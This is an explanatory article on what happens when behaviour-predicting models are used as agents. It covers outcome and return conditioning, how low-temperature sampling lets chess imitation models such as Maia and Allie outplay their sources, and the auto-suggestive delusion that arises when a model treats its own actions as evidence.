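# Simulating agents with predictive models: what conditioning on an outcome does to the quality of play

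## How does a model that predicts behaviour become a player?

A predictive model of behaviour learns from records of what agents did, and its only task is to assign a probability to each thing that could come next, such as a chess move, a trade or a word on a web page. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that builds agents, also gives them a goal. The agent picks each action by a policy, the environment responds, and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole game or task (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A predictive model is instead trained only to forecast accurately.

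A predictive model becomes a player, or simulated agent, when somebody carries out the actions it predicts. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, use the example of a chess grandmaster. A model that can predict the grandmaster's moves can also generate new ones, so it can play. They warn that this player is usually less capable than the expert who produced the data, even when the model predicts as well as it could.

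Still, the method can produce a strong player. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on 160,000 games of Go between people on an internet server. For each position, the network assigned a probability to each of the board's 361 points, and training raised the probability of the point where the person had played. On positions kept out of training, its most probable move matched the human's 55% of the time. By playing its most probable move every turn, without looking ahead, the network won 97% of its games against GnuGo, a conventional program that searches through continuations.

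The network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) also plays chess without search, at grandmaster level in fast online games, but it learned to predict the values that Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, gives to each legal move, rather than the moves people make. Its strength comes from those engine values, so it is little evidence of how well a model trained to predict people would play.

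### Whose policy is it?

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the training data, and it is usually a blend of different players' policies. Suppose that in some chess position strong players castle 90% of the time and weak players 20%, and that strong players account for a fifth of the games. Under the behaviour policy, the probability of castling is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. Neither group castles 34% of the time, but 34% is the correct forecast for a model that has no information about who is playing. A model that is given the earlier moves can forecast better, because a run of strong moves makes it more likely that the player is strong, which raises the forecast towards 90%.

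The agent's play also depends on how the program chooses a move from the forecast. It can draw a move at random according to the forecast probabilities, or it can favour the more likely moves. A setting called the temperature, T, controls this. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the simulated agent castles 34% of the time, and at T = 0.5 it castles 21% of the time. With T near zero it never castles, although the strong players nearly always do.

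### Three requests

There are three quite different things to ask of such a model.

The plainest is the next action with nothing added, P(action | situation). The answer is the behaviour policy, blend and all.

One can instead ask for the action of an agent with a stated ability, which is called skill conditioning. In the castling example, the answer for a strong player is 90%. Most of the games in Maddison and colleagues' Go data came from weaker players, so a network trained on everything would mainly have imitated those players. They therefore gave their network the rank of the player to move as an extra input, from 1 dan to 9 dan, and could then choose the rank at playing time. Against a fixed network trained without ranks, the model won 49% of games when set to 1 dan, 60% at 5 dan and 68% at 9 dan.

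The remaining request is for the action of an agent who goes on to win. This is outcome conditioning, or success conditioning when the outcome is a plain yes or no. It is the odd one of the three, since it conditions on something that has not happened yet. For a model of complete records that is no obstacle. The probability that an agent takes an action and then wins can be split up in two ways:

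P(action) × P(win | action) = P(win) × P(action | win)

with every term taken in the same situation. Dividing by P(win), which is the same for all actions, gives Bayes' rule for outcome conditioning:

P(action | win) ∝ P(win | action) × P(action)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The model weights how often past agents chose the action by how often they won after choosing it.

Suppose 1,000 recorded games between players of equal strength reach the same position. In 900 of them the player retreats a knight, and in 100 the player sacrifices it. The retreat wins half the time, which makes 450 wins, and the sacrifice wins 80% of the time, which makes 80. Of the 530 winners, 450 retreated, so the probability that a player who went on to win retreated is 85%. Conditioning on a win raises the probability of the sacrifice only from 10% to 15%.

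This is a perfectly accurate forecast about past players but poor advice. Somebody who wanted advice would ignore how popular the moves are and compare their win rates, 80% and 50%. Conditioning on winning does not remove the popularity term. At a temperature near zero, the program will retreat every time and, assuming the same win rates hold in its own games, win 50% of them, while the players it learned from won 53%. The win rates also reflect how the recorded players handled the rest of the game, which is another reason why conditioning on winning need not give best play.

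Conditioning multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their success rates (here 80/50, or 1.6), so it changes the odds very little when the success rates are close. An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever outcome the model is conditioned on. A real network may generalise beyond its data, though this does not follow from the rule.

### From a win to a score

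The same rule works when the outcome is a total score, and is then called return conditioning. Schmidhuber (2019) proposed building agents this way in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards from actions, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning takes as input a command to get a given reward within a given time, and outputs an action. Training examples are plentiful because any stretch of past behaviour correctly demonstrates how to get the reward it received. Schmidhuber estimates that a single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

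Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm and showed that in the simplest case it amounts to counting. This means finding every stretch of the records that starts in the present state and earns the desired return in the desired time, then calculating the share that began with each action. In their toy example, one action from the starting state earns 2 points but leads to a state where the only move loses 1 point. Another action earns 1 point and ends the episode. The command "2 points in one step" selects the first action, and "1 point in one step" selects the second. "1 point in two steps" selects the first again, because 2 − 1 = 1. Each command specifies a particular return rather than the highest possible one, and the agent achieves that return in the specified time if the records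 contain a case of it.

The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Decision Transformer* (2021). It uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which predicts items in a sequence from the items before them. It learns from a fixed set of recordings, whereas in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments with upside-down reinforcement learning, the agent keeps adding its own new attempts to the data.

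For each moment of a recorded episode, Chen and colleagues compute the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from then until the end. An episode with rewards 0, 3, 0 and 2 has returns-to-go of 5, 5, 2 and 2. They then write the episode out as one sequence, giving the return-to-go, state and action of each step in that order. The network learns to predict each action from the items before it, going back a limited number of steps (30 in most of their Atari video games). Because the return-to-go comes before the action, the network learns the probability of an action given the recent history and the score still to come.

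During play, the future score is unknown, so the user supplies a target, such as 5. The network takes the target and the first state as input and outputs an action. The program carries out the action, subtracts the reward from the target, and adds the new target and the new state to the sequence. Once the agent has earned 3 points, the target is 2. The loop repeats until the episode ends. Nothing in it checks whether the target can be reached from the current state or compares one action with another.

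Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with random walks on a small graph, where each step that doesn't reach the goal loses a point. After training only on these walks, the model produced shortest paths when they conditioned it on the highest possible return. In their tests on simulated robots, the benefit of conditioning depended on the training data. On the HalfCheetah running task, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100, the Decision Transformer scored 42.6 and plain imitation with no target scored 43.1 when all the data came from a single middling policy. When half the data came from an expert, the Decision Transformer scored 86.8 and imitation 59.9. Bayes' rule would lead one to expect this, because a high target helps by picking out the better agents in a mixture, and data from one middling agent leaves little to pick out.

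The transformer seems to be optional. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of such methods, in which the outcome can be a score, a place the agent reaches later, or anything else one can compute from the rest of the episode. In the paper's tests, a plain two-layer network did about as well as the more elaborate systems. These methods were comparatively weak on data from random behaviour, so the graph example probably overstates how well they work.

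### Language models as predictors of many authors

A base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, fits the same description. The agents are the people who wrote the text, the actions are words, and the behaviour policy is a blend of everyone in the training data. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy example to show what a predictor has to learn from such a blend. Andreas trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single unnamed author. There were three kinds of author in equal numbers. One kind believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, contradictions included. Of the new articles the network wrote, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the other 36% only with the author who believes everything.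 So the network did not express one consistent set of beliefs across articles, but within an article it mostly wrote as one kind of author. Its internal state halfway through an article revealed the author's type with 98% accuracy.

On this view, a prompt is a way of choosing the author, so it can condition the model on skill through words. Andreas points to an experiment with questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. With a standard prompt, the model answered roughly 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised that to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%, though neither prompt contained any information about the questions.

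The choice of author is never final, however. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a model to a player of twenty questions who has not thought of an object. Each answer is consistent with the ones before it, and when the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits. If the model generates that last reply again, it may name a different object. They argue that the model likewise holds a distribution of characters that fit the text so far, and that each new word narrows it.

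Most people only use post-trained models, which are base models that developers have trained further, with examples or rewards, to act as assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, think these models still simulate characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the base model can produce, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete that account is. An experiment in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives it some support. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of two post-trained models that corresponds to the assistant character, then pushed the matching base models along it. The base models tended to write as helpful types of human, which suggests that much of the assistant character existed before post-training.

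In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) put more weight on what post-training loses. They compared base and post-trained versions of the same models on human conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own output, as a good model of human speakers should. The post-trained versions predicted their own output very well and human replies much less well. Role-play does not fully undo the change, since *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that a post-trained model playing a character keeps a core of the assistant's internal features.

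In a base model, the phrase "play like a beginner" is evidence about who is acting, whereas in a post-trained model it functions largely as an instruction to the assistant, which then imitates a beginner. Bayes' rule also applies less well to a post-trained model, because P(action) is supposed to be a frequency in recorded behaviour, and training on rewards shifts the probabilities towards whatever earned the reward.

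## How well does a model play when it only imitates?

A model of average behaviour often plays better or worse than the average level. How well it plays depends on how the program picks a move from the forecast and on what kind of mistakes the players in the data make.

Suppose a position has one good move and three bad ones, and 40% of players choose the good move while 20% choose each bad one. A perfect model predicts these shares. If the program samples its moves from that prediction, it plays the good move 40% of the time, just as the players do. If it always plays the most common move, it plays the good move every time, even though most players choose a bad one.

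Now suppose that 60% of players fall for the same trap and 40% find the good move. Random draws are again right 40% of the time, but the most common move is now the trap, and a program that always plays it is always wrong. Temperatures between these extremes give results in between:

| Temperature | Good move found, errors spread over three moves | Good move found, errors all on one move |
|---|---|---|
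| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both columns. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the most popular move more often, which helps when players make different mistakes but hurts when many make the same one.

### The majority-vote argument

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this into a theory. They say that a model transcends its sources when its average reward is higher than that of the best single source. In their setting, k experts all face the same situations and contribute equally to the data, so a perfect model is the plain average of their policies:

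f̂(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

Here x is the situation, y is the action and f_i is the policy of expert i.

The paper's first result is that a model that imitates several players and samples at temperature 1 can't outscore the best of them on average. Expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the players' policies averages their expected rewards, and an average can't exceed its largest member. If three players would score 30, 50 and 70, a model that samples from their average policy would score 50 on average.

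At low temperatures, the model can beat its best source. Taking the action with the highest average probability works like a vote in which each expert may split a single vote between several moves. The paper calls this a majority vote, but a plurality is enough, as the 40% above shows. It proves that the model beats its best source at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the policy of always taking the top choice does so. The proof relies only on the model's reward converging to the reward of the top choice, so it doesn't establish whether the experts' favourite move is good.

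They also describe two cases in which a low-temperature model outplays the experts it imitates. In the first, a single expert plays the best move most of the time and a random move otherwise. The best move always has the highest probability, so the model plays perfectly and beats the expert by being consistent. In the second, the model imitates a group of specialists, each perfect in one kind of position and random in all others. With five specialists and ten legal moves, the best move gets a probability of 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/10 = 28%, and every other move gets 8%. The most probable move is therefore the best one in every position, even though four of the five specialists are guessing.

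A vote can pick the best move even when every voter's favourite move is wrong. Suppose one player chooses error A 60% of the time and the best move 40%, while another chooses error B 60% and the best move 40%. On average, the best move gets 40% and each error gets 30%, so the best move wins because the two players make different errors.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that data is unlimited, that the network can fit any function, and that all the experts meet the same situations equally often. It also gives each move its own reward, whereas a chess game has one result. And after roughly the fifteenth move, almost every chess position is new, so the data usually has no expert moves for it. The network has to infer from similar positions which move experts would have chosen most often.

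### Chess models trained below a ceiling

To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained transformers on games from Lichess, a free chess website, each with a maximum player rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Ratings rise with wins and fall with losses. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) puts the average Lichess rating at 1525, with 5% of players below 1000. The training data contained the written moves and result of each game, but no picture of the board, statement of the rules or player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the Stockfish engine, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

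At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. They beat their ceilings only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model with the ceiling of 1000 had learned from roughly the weakest twentieth of the site's players and reached about the site's average.

The authors also looked at where the improvement came from. They took positions from 100 games by the model with the 1000 ceiling and used Stockfish to judge the moves it would choose at different temperatures:

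| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The gain averaged about two percentage points across positions, but was above five points in some. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that a vote removes many of the blunders.

The model with the 1500 ceiling didn't exceed it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because its data lacked diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may be "a noisy 1500 rated player", but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, they found that players' moves varied less as the ceiling rose.

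This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because common positions are mostly openings, and a wide spread of moves doesn't show that errors are independent. Two models with different ceilings also both ended up near 1500, so perhaps a network of this size, playing without the board as input, can't play much better whatever it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

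Lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. According to the paper, however, removing errors from human play is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond any human expert.

### When some sources know more than others

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to sources who don't all write about the same things. They simulated experts who each held some correct and some false beliefs about fictional people and places, generated text from those beliefs, and trained language models on it. Voting worked well when the false beliefs were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

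Real misconceptions are often shared, though, and then voting fails as it did with the chess trap. A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues replace the equal weights in the average with g(i|x), the probability that source i produced the situation x:

f̄(y|x) = g(1|x) × f₁(y|x) + … + g(k|x) × f_k(y|x)

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples at temperature 1 is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. So the rule that sampling never beats the best source depends on weighting the sources equally. For two sources, the paper proves that transcendence at temperature 1 requires each source to appear more often, on balance,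 on the questions where it is the better one. In the paper's experiments, accuracy came close to 100% with enough experts, even when each knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as the experts mostly kept to their own subjects.

Another test used questions that no single expert could answer, because each answer combined two facts known to different experts. These questions were much harder. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guess from word patterns. When it first wrote out the intermediate fact, it got over 60% right.

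Selection by subject probably matters less in chess than in writing, since a chess player has to move in every position that arises. But the situation x can include the earlier moves of the game, which give some evidence of who is playing.

### Reading a player's strength from the moves

The weights g(i|x) follow from Bayes' rule. The model multiplies how common each kind of player is by how likely that kind of player was to make the moves so far.

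Suppose a game contains several decisions like the castling one. At each, strong players find the good move 90% of the time and weak players 20%, independently from one decision to the next. A fifth of players are strong, so the odds that a player is strong start at 1 to 4. Each good move multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the probability that the player is strong from 20% to 53% after one good move, 84% after two and 96% after three. Over those three moves, the forecast that the player will find the next good move rises from 34% to 87%. A bad move divides the odds by 8, because strong players make one 10% of the time and weak players 80%. One bad move after three good ones brings the probability that the player is strong back down to 74%.

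The earlier moves in a game also change which move the network forecasts as most likely. After a single good move, the forecast for castling is already 57%, so a program at a temperature near zero switches from never castling to always castling. The same network can therefore play well or badly at the same temperature, depending on the game it is continuing. Moves that the network chose itself affect its forecasts in the same way, which causes a separate problem.

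There is reasonable evidence that real networks can use such information. The network in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia identified the type of author from the text so far. In chess, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that reliably identified individual players from a few of their games, so the moves carry a good deal of information about the player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that showing a network the last six moves by each side improved its predictions by about three percentage points. Each of their networks learned from players of nearly equal rating, so that gain must come mostly from something other than overall strength, such as a player's plan or habits.

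### Models built to match people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia to predict human moves, not to play well. Maia is a family of nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. At its best, each network matched between 50.8% and 52.9% of human moves. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41%, and Leela, a strong engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead weakened it but didn't make its moves more typical of weak players.

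Maia also predicts mistakes. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that when a human makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Voting can't remove these errors because players share them.

Each Maia plays above the level of the players it learned from. Anderson and colleagues compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose mistakes tend to average out. Most of the networks were best at predicting the moves of players one rating band above those they trained on, which fits this explanation.

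A newer model, Allie, shows the effect of sampling more directly. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million fast games. It uses both players' ratings and all the moves so far to predict a human's next move, how long the human would think, and who will win. It matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for Maia on the same test. The third version of Maia, which Monroe and colleagues released in 2026, has the current best result on that test, at 57.1%.

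Even a perfect forecaster would score far below 100% on this measure. In the opening example, it would name the played move only 40% of the time, because that is the most popular move's share. Even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that the measure doesn't account for this variability at all. It checks only the model's top choice, not whether the other moves get the right probabilities, which matters because a program that samples will play those moves too.

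To test playing strength separately, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had Maia and four versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table shows each program's estimated rating in games against weak and strong opponents. The last column is the average gap between the program's rating and its opponents' ratings across all levels.

| Program | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players | Average gap |
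|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest available level | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, sampling at the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, top choice, set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie, fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, search adapted to the position | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Results against weak players are close to what the theory predicts. Allie, which samples its moves, played close to the level it was imitating, while Maia, which takes its most probable move, played about 150 points higher. A version of Allie that also takes its most probable move was far stronger still, but it was set to imitate a 2500-rated player, so taking the top move instead of sampling accounts for only part of the difference.

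Imitating strong players produces weaker play than theirs. Allie was set to play like a 2500-rated player but reached a rating of only 2136. A perfect predictor that samples its moves would have no such gap, so Allie's predictions must be missing something that strong players do. Always playing the most probable move raised the rating only to 2260. This change won't help much if the network's predictions don't distinguish a move that loses a piece from one that doesn't.

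### What search adds

Imitation alone seems to lack calculation. In the last two rows of the table, Allie looks ahead by trying out continuations, guided by the model's own move probabilities, and scoring the resulting positions with the model's prediction of who will win. It then prefers moves whose continuations score well. Both versions examined about 50 continuations per move on average. The adaptive version examined more of them where the model predicted that a human would think for longer, and this added about 200 rating points against the strongest opponents. All the knowledge still came from human games, but the program no longer simply played the predicted move.

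Search can also improve predictions of human moves, at least for very strong players. From a rating of about 2300 upwards, Allie predicted moves better with adaptive search than without it. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) covers even stronger players, using a network given both the third Maia's forecast and Stockfish's evaluation of the 16 most likely moves. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Training on the same data without Stockfish's evaluations showed that they were responsible for the gain. The top group had only 105 players, however, and any who secretly used an engine would produce the same pattern. Carlson removed known bots and flagged accounts, which had made up most of the raw data at that level.

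The evidence on weaker players is less clear. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that a small amount of search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse, whereas Allie's search slightly raised its overall accuracy, to 55.9%. Maia's loss may have come from the particular search used with it. Another plausible explanation is that club players in fast games mostly play the move that looks natural.

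### Learning from an engine's values

The other way to get stronger play is to change what the network predicts. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, the network learned to predict Stockfish's values for moves in positions from 10 million human games (a dataset called ChessBench). Each value is an estimated chance of winning, so in the position with the 60% trap, the trap's popularity doesn't affect the values.

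The same work compared this with behavioural cloning, which means training only on the chosen move. Stockfish chose the moves, so the comparison measures the effect of copying without human error. With data from the same number of games, the network trained on the value of each move was rated 492 points higher than the clone. Part of that lead came from having more training data, because each position supplies one best move but about 30 values. With the same number of training examples, the lead shrank to 252 points.

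The researchers' main explanation for the remaining gap is that the best move alone gives the model little information. It doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. They suspect that training on the engine's probabilities for all the moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't try it.

Even with training values from an engine, the largest network was rated 2299 in a tournament among programs, about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied those values. Like Allie at the 2500 level, it had to reproduce in one step what its source had worked out by search.

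## What goes wrong when a model reads its own moves as evidence?

An expert's action often reveals something the expert knew. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a trader who can always tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, perhaps from data nobody else has. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, and so always makes a profit. The records list the trades and the profits, but not the information behind them. Anyone who reads in these records that the trader has just bought can safely conclude that the price is about to rise.

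If rises and falls are equally common, a model trained on the records correctly learns that the trader buys half the time and that a profit follows whether the trader buys or sells. To simulate the trader, a program draws an action from the model's forecast, which amounts to tossing a coin. Because the toss is unrelated to the share price, the simulated trader makes a profit only half the time. But once the simulated action is in the record, the model predicts a profit with certainty, because every purchase and every sale in the training data led to one.

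Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error an auto-suggestive delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact, as though the original agent had chosen the action. The hidden fact is a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and what follows it.

The simulated trader earns less than the expert because it lacks the expert's information, not because of the delusion, and better forecasts won't supply that information. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls this loss the imitation gap. In its example, one door opens with a known code and is worth 1 point, while another, whose location changes, is worth 2. An expert who knows the location always goes straight to the 2-point door, so a student who copies the expert never uses the 1-point door and guesses among the others.

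On top of that loss, the delusion makes the model falsely confident. This does no harm in a single trade, because the trade is already over when the model makes its wrong prediction. It becomes harmful when later decisions depend on the prediction, such as whether to buy more shares or check the price again.

### Seeing an action and setting one

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. Somebody who watches the expert should update by Bayes' rule:

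P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the correct update is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a), from the theory of causality, marks an intervention, where something other than the usual agent set the action to a. The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. The model must drop this factor when the action is its own, but it can still learn from what happens afterwards, through P(o | θ, a).

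For the trader, seeing a purchase gives

P(rise | buy) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

while P(rise | do(buy)) stays at 0.5, and so does the probability of a profit.

The right update depends on whether the trader's buying causes the price to rise. If the trader's orders were large enough to push the price up, a model could correctly predict a rise after its own purchase. The records could look the same either way, so the model can't determine from them which formula to use.

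Ortega and colleagues show what happens over many steps with five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A fairly good expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that doesn't know which machine is best picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing. That result should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 8%. If the model also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33%. The choice outweighs the loss because the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't.

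A win would multiply the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by 18, and a loss would still double them. Every play therefore makes the chosen machine look better, whatever the result, and the first few random choices can determine which machine the model settles on. In the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print, two settled on a wrong machine. One of those played it 19 times out of 20 and won 5 times. All three runs that used the intervention formula ended up mostly playing the right machine. Three runs prove little by themselves, but we would expect this pattern from the arithmetic.

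Researchers who train machines to copy demonstrations call a similar problem latching, where the learner keeps repeating its last action. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) traces it to the same mistake. The learner treats its first action as the expert's, even if that action was random. Experts who know the hidden fact tend to act consistently, so the learner repeats the action.

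Douglas and colleagues also imagine a language model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its text now contains the claim that Maxwell is the author, and people who write such a sentence have usually looked it up, so the model continues as if the claim were true. This may explain some of the confident false statements that language models make, but neither paper tests the idea on a large language model. Invented details in survey prompts can mislead a model in a related way.

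### When nothing relevant was hidden

No delusion arises if the record contains everything that both influenced the expert's choice and bears on the outcome. If the record included the trader's private data, the purchase would provide no further evidence, and the two formulas would agree. According to Ortega and colleagues, the effect is also negligible when the observations reveal enough about the hidden fact.

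A fact hidden from both the expert and the model is usually harmless, because the expert's actions can't reveal it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes an exception. It distinguishes privileged information, which the expert can see, from noise that the expert can't see but that can still contaminate the recorded actions and create false correlations.

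A network can mistake its own moves for evidence even in chess, where both players see the whole board. In principle the position determines whether a queen sacrifice works, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would learn nothing new about the position from seeing one. But a real network's computing power is limited, and a grandmaster's sacrifice is good evidence that the grandmaster has calculated a win. When the network samples the same move, it has done no such calculation, yet it may well forecast the rest of the game as if the sacrifice were sound.

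### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues designed a game to measure the delusion. A padlock has 15 two-way switches that start in random positions, and the player flips one switch per turn until they all match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the first ten digits but not the last five.

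The paper's appendix explains the delusion with a smaller lock with three unknown switches, all starting at 0. A player who flips them one after another tries 000, 100, 110 and 111, four of the eight possible codes. An expert flips all three only if the code is 111, so after the third flip the model predicts with near certainty that the lock will open. But if the model chose those flips without information about the code, half of the possible codes remain untried.

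To measure this, the researchers compared the model's probability that the lock would open with the true probability, using the KL divergence. This is a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, and is zero when the probabilities agree. The researchers then let the model play and trained it further on its games, relabelling any game where it had not found the code as a failure. For comparison, they trained another model only on games of random flips.

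| Training data | Delusion measure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own attempts | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

Training the model on its own attempts removed most of its false confidence but hardly improved its play. The unrounded success rates are exactly what 1,667, 1,746 and 5 wins in 10,240 games would give. If that was the number of games, the gain of 79 wins could easily be chance. The expert games clearly helped, since the model trained without them almost never opened the lock.

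The paper's descriptions of the lock differ. The main text has ten fixed and five random digits, a figure has three fixed and two random, and the appendix has three of each. The figure is a simplified drawing, but it isn't clear which lock was used for the delusion measure. The measure's first value, 1.3863, is the natural logarithm of 4, which a model would score if it were certain of success when the true chance was one in four. This fits a lock with two random binary digits better than one with five. The result is still in the direction the theory predicts.

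### Two ways to remove the delusion

The reason why such retraining works is simple. In the expert's records, the hidden fact and the action go together. The share of purchases that lead to a profit is therefore

P(profit | buy) = Σ P(profit | θ, buy) × P(θ | buy) = 1

where the sum runs over the two possibilities for θ, rise and fall. When the model trades at random, its purchases have nothing to do with θ, so P(θ | buy) equals P(θ). In records of its own trades, the same share becomes

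P(profit | buy) = Σ P(profit | θ, buy) × P(θ) = 0.5

This is exactly the intervention probability, and the model can learn it through ordinary training on the new records. Douglas and colleagues prove the general case. The model doesn't need to see θ, but each attempt needs a freshly drawn θ and a record of what really happened. The old records can also distort the model's predictions. If the training data contained equal numbers of expert and random purchases, with nothing to tell them apart, the model would predict a 75% chance of profit.

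Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's own text goes back into its training data without the real outcome, further training will confirm the model's delusions.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy, counterfactual teaching, which needs an expert who knows the hidden fact θ. The model predicts what the expert would do and samples an action of its own. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. Training uses the expert's answer only for this penalty, and the game continues from the model's action. The model's past actions therefore depend on θ only through earlier outcomes, while the expert's answers depend on it directly. Ortega and colleagues prove that the best possible forecast under this scheme is P(next action | do(past actions), past outcomes), which is the forecast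 the model needs.

A collection of recorded games can't replace the live expert. Once the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's move doesn't help, because the hidden fact may be different in that game. More recordings won't solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues described as open in 2021. A later work, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, presents algorithms for such data that use a game's history to infer what the expert could see.

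Of the two remedies, retraining on attempts needs an environment where failure is tolerable, and counterfactual teaching needs a patient expert. Neither gives the model the information it lacks, so a trader free of delusion would still profit only half the time.

### When the hidden fact is the player's own skill

A game record also leaves out how good the player is. In the earlier castling example, one bad move lowers the probability that the player is strong from 20% to 3%, and the forecast of a good move next from 34% to 22%. The forecast still falls if the program drew that bad move at random, even though the move is then no evidence of the program's ability.

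This differs from the trader's delusion in an important way. The share price doesn't change to suit the model's forecast, but the program's next move does follow the forecast, so a prediction of weak play comes true. Over many games sampled at temperature 1, the program would play like a strong player in a fifth of them and like a weak one in the rest. As an imitation of the whole group, that is correct. For anyone who wants good play it is a nuisance, because one unlucky draw can commit the program to playing badly. Stating the player's rating should help, since a bad move from a known strong player says little about the next one. (A model can also wrongly expect weak moves later in the game before it has made any mistake, which is a separate problem.)

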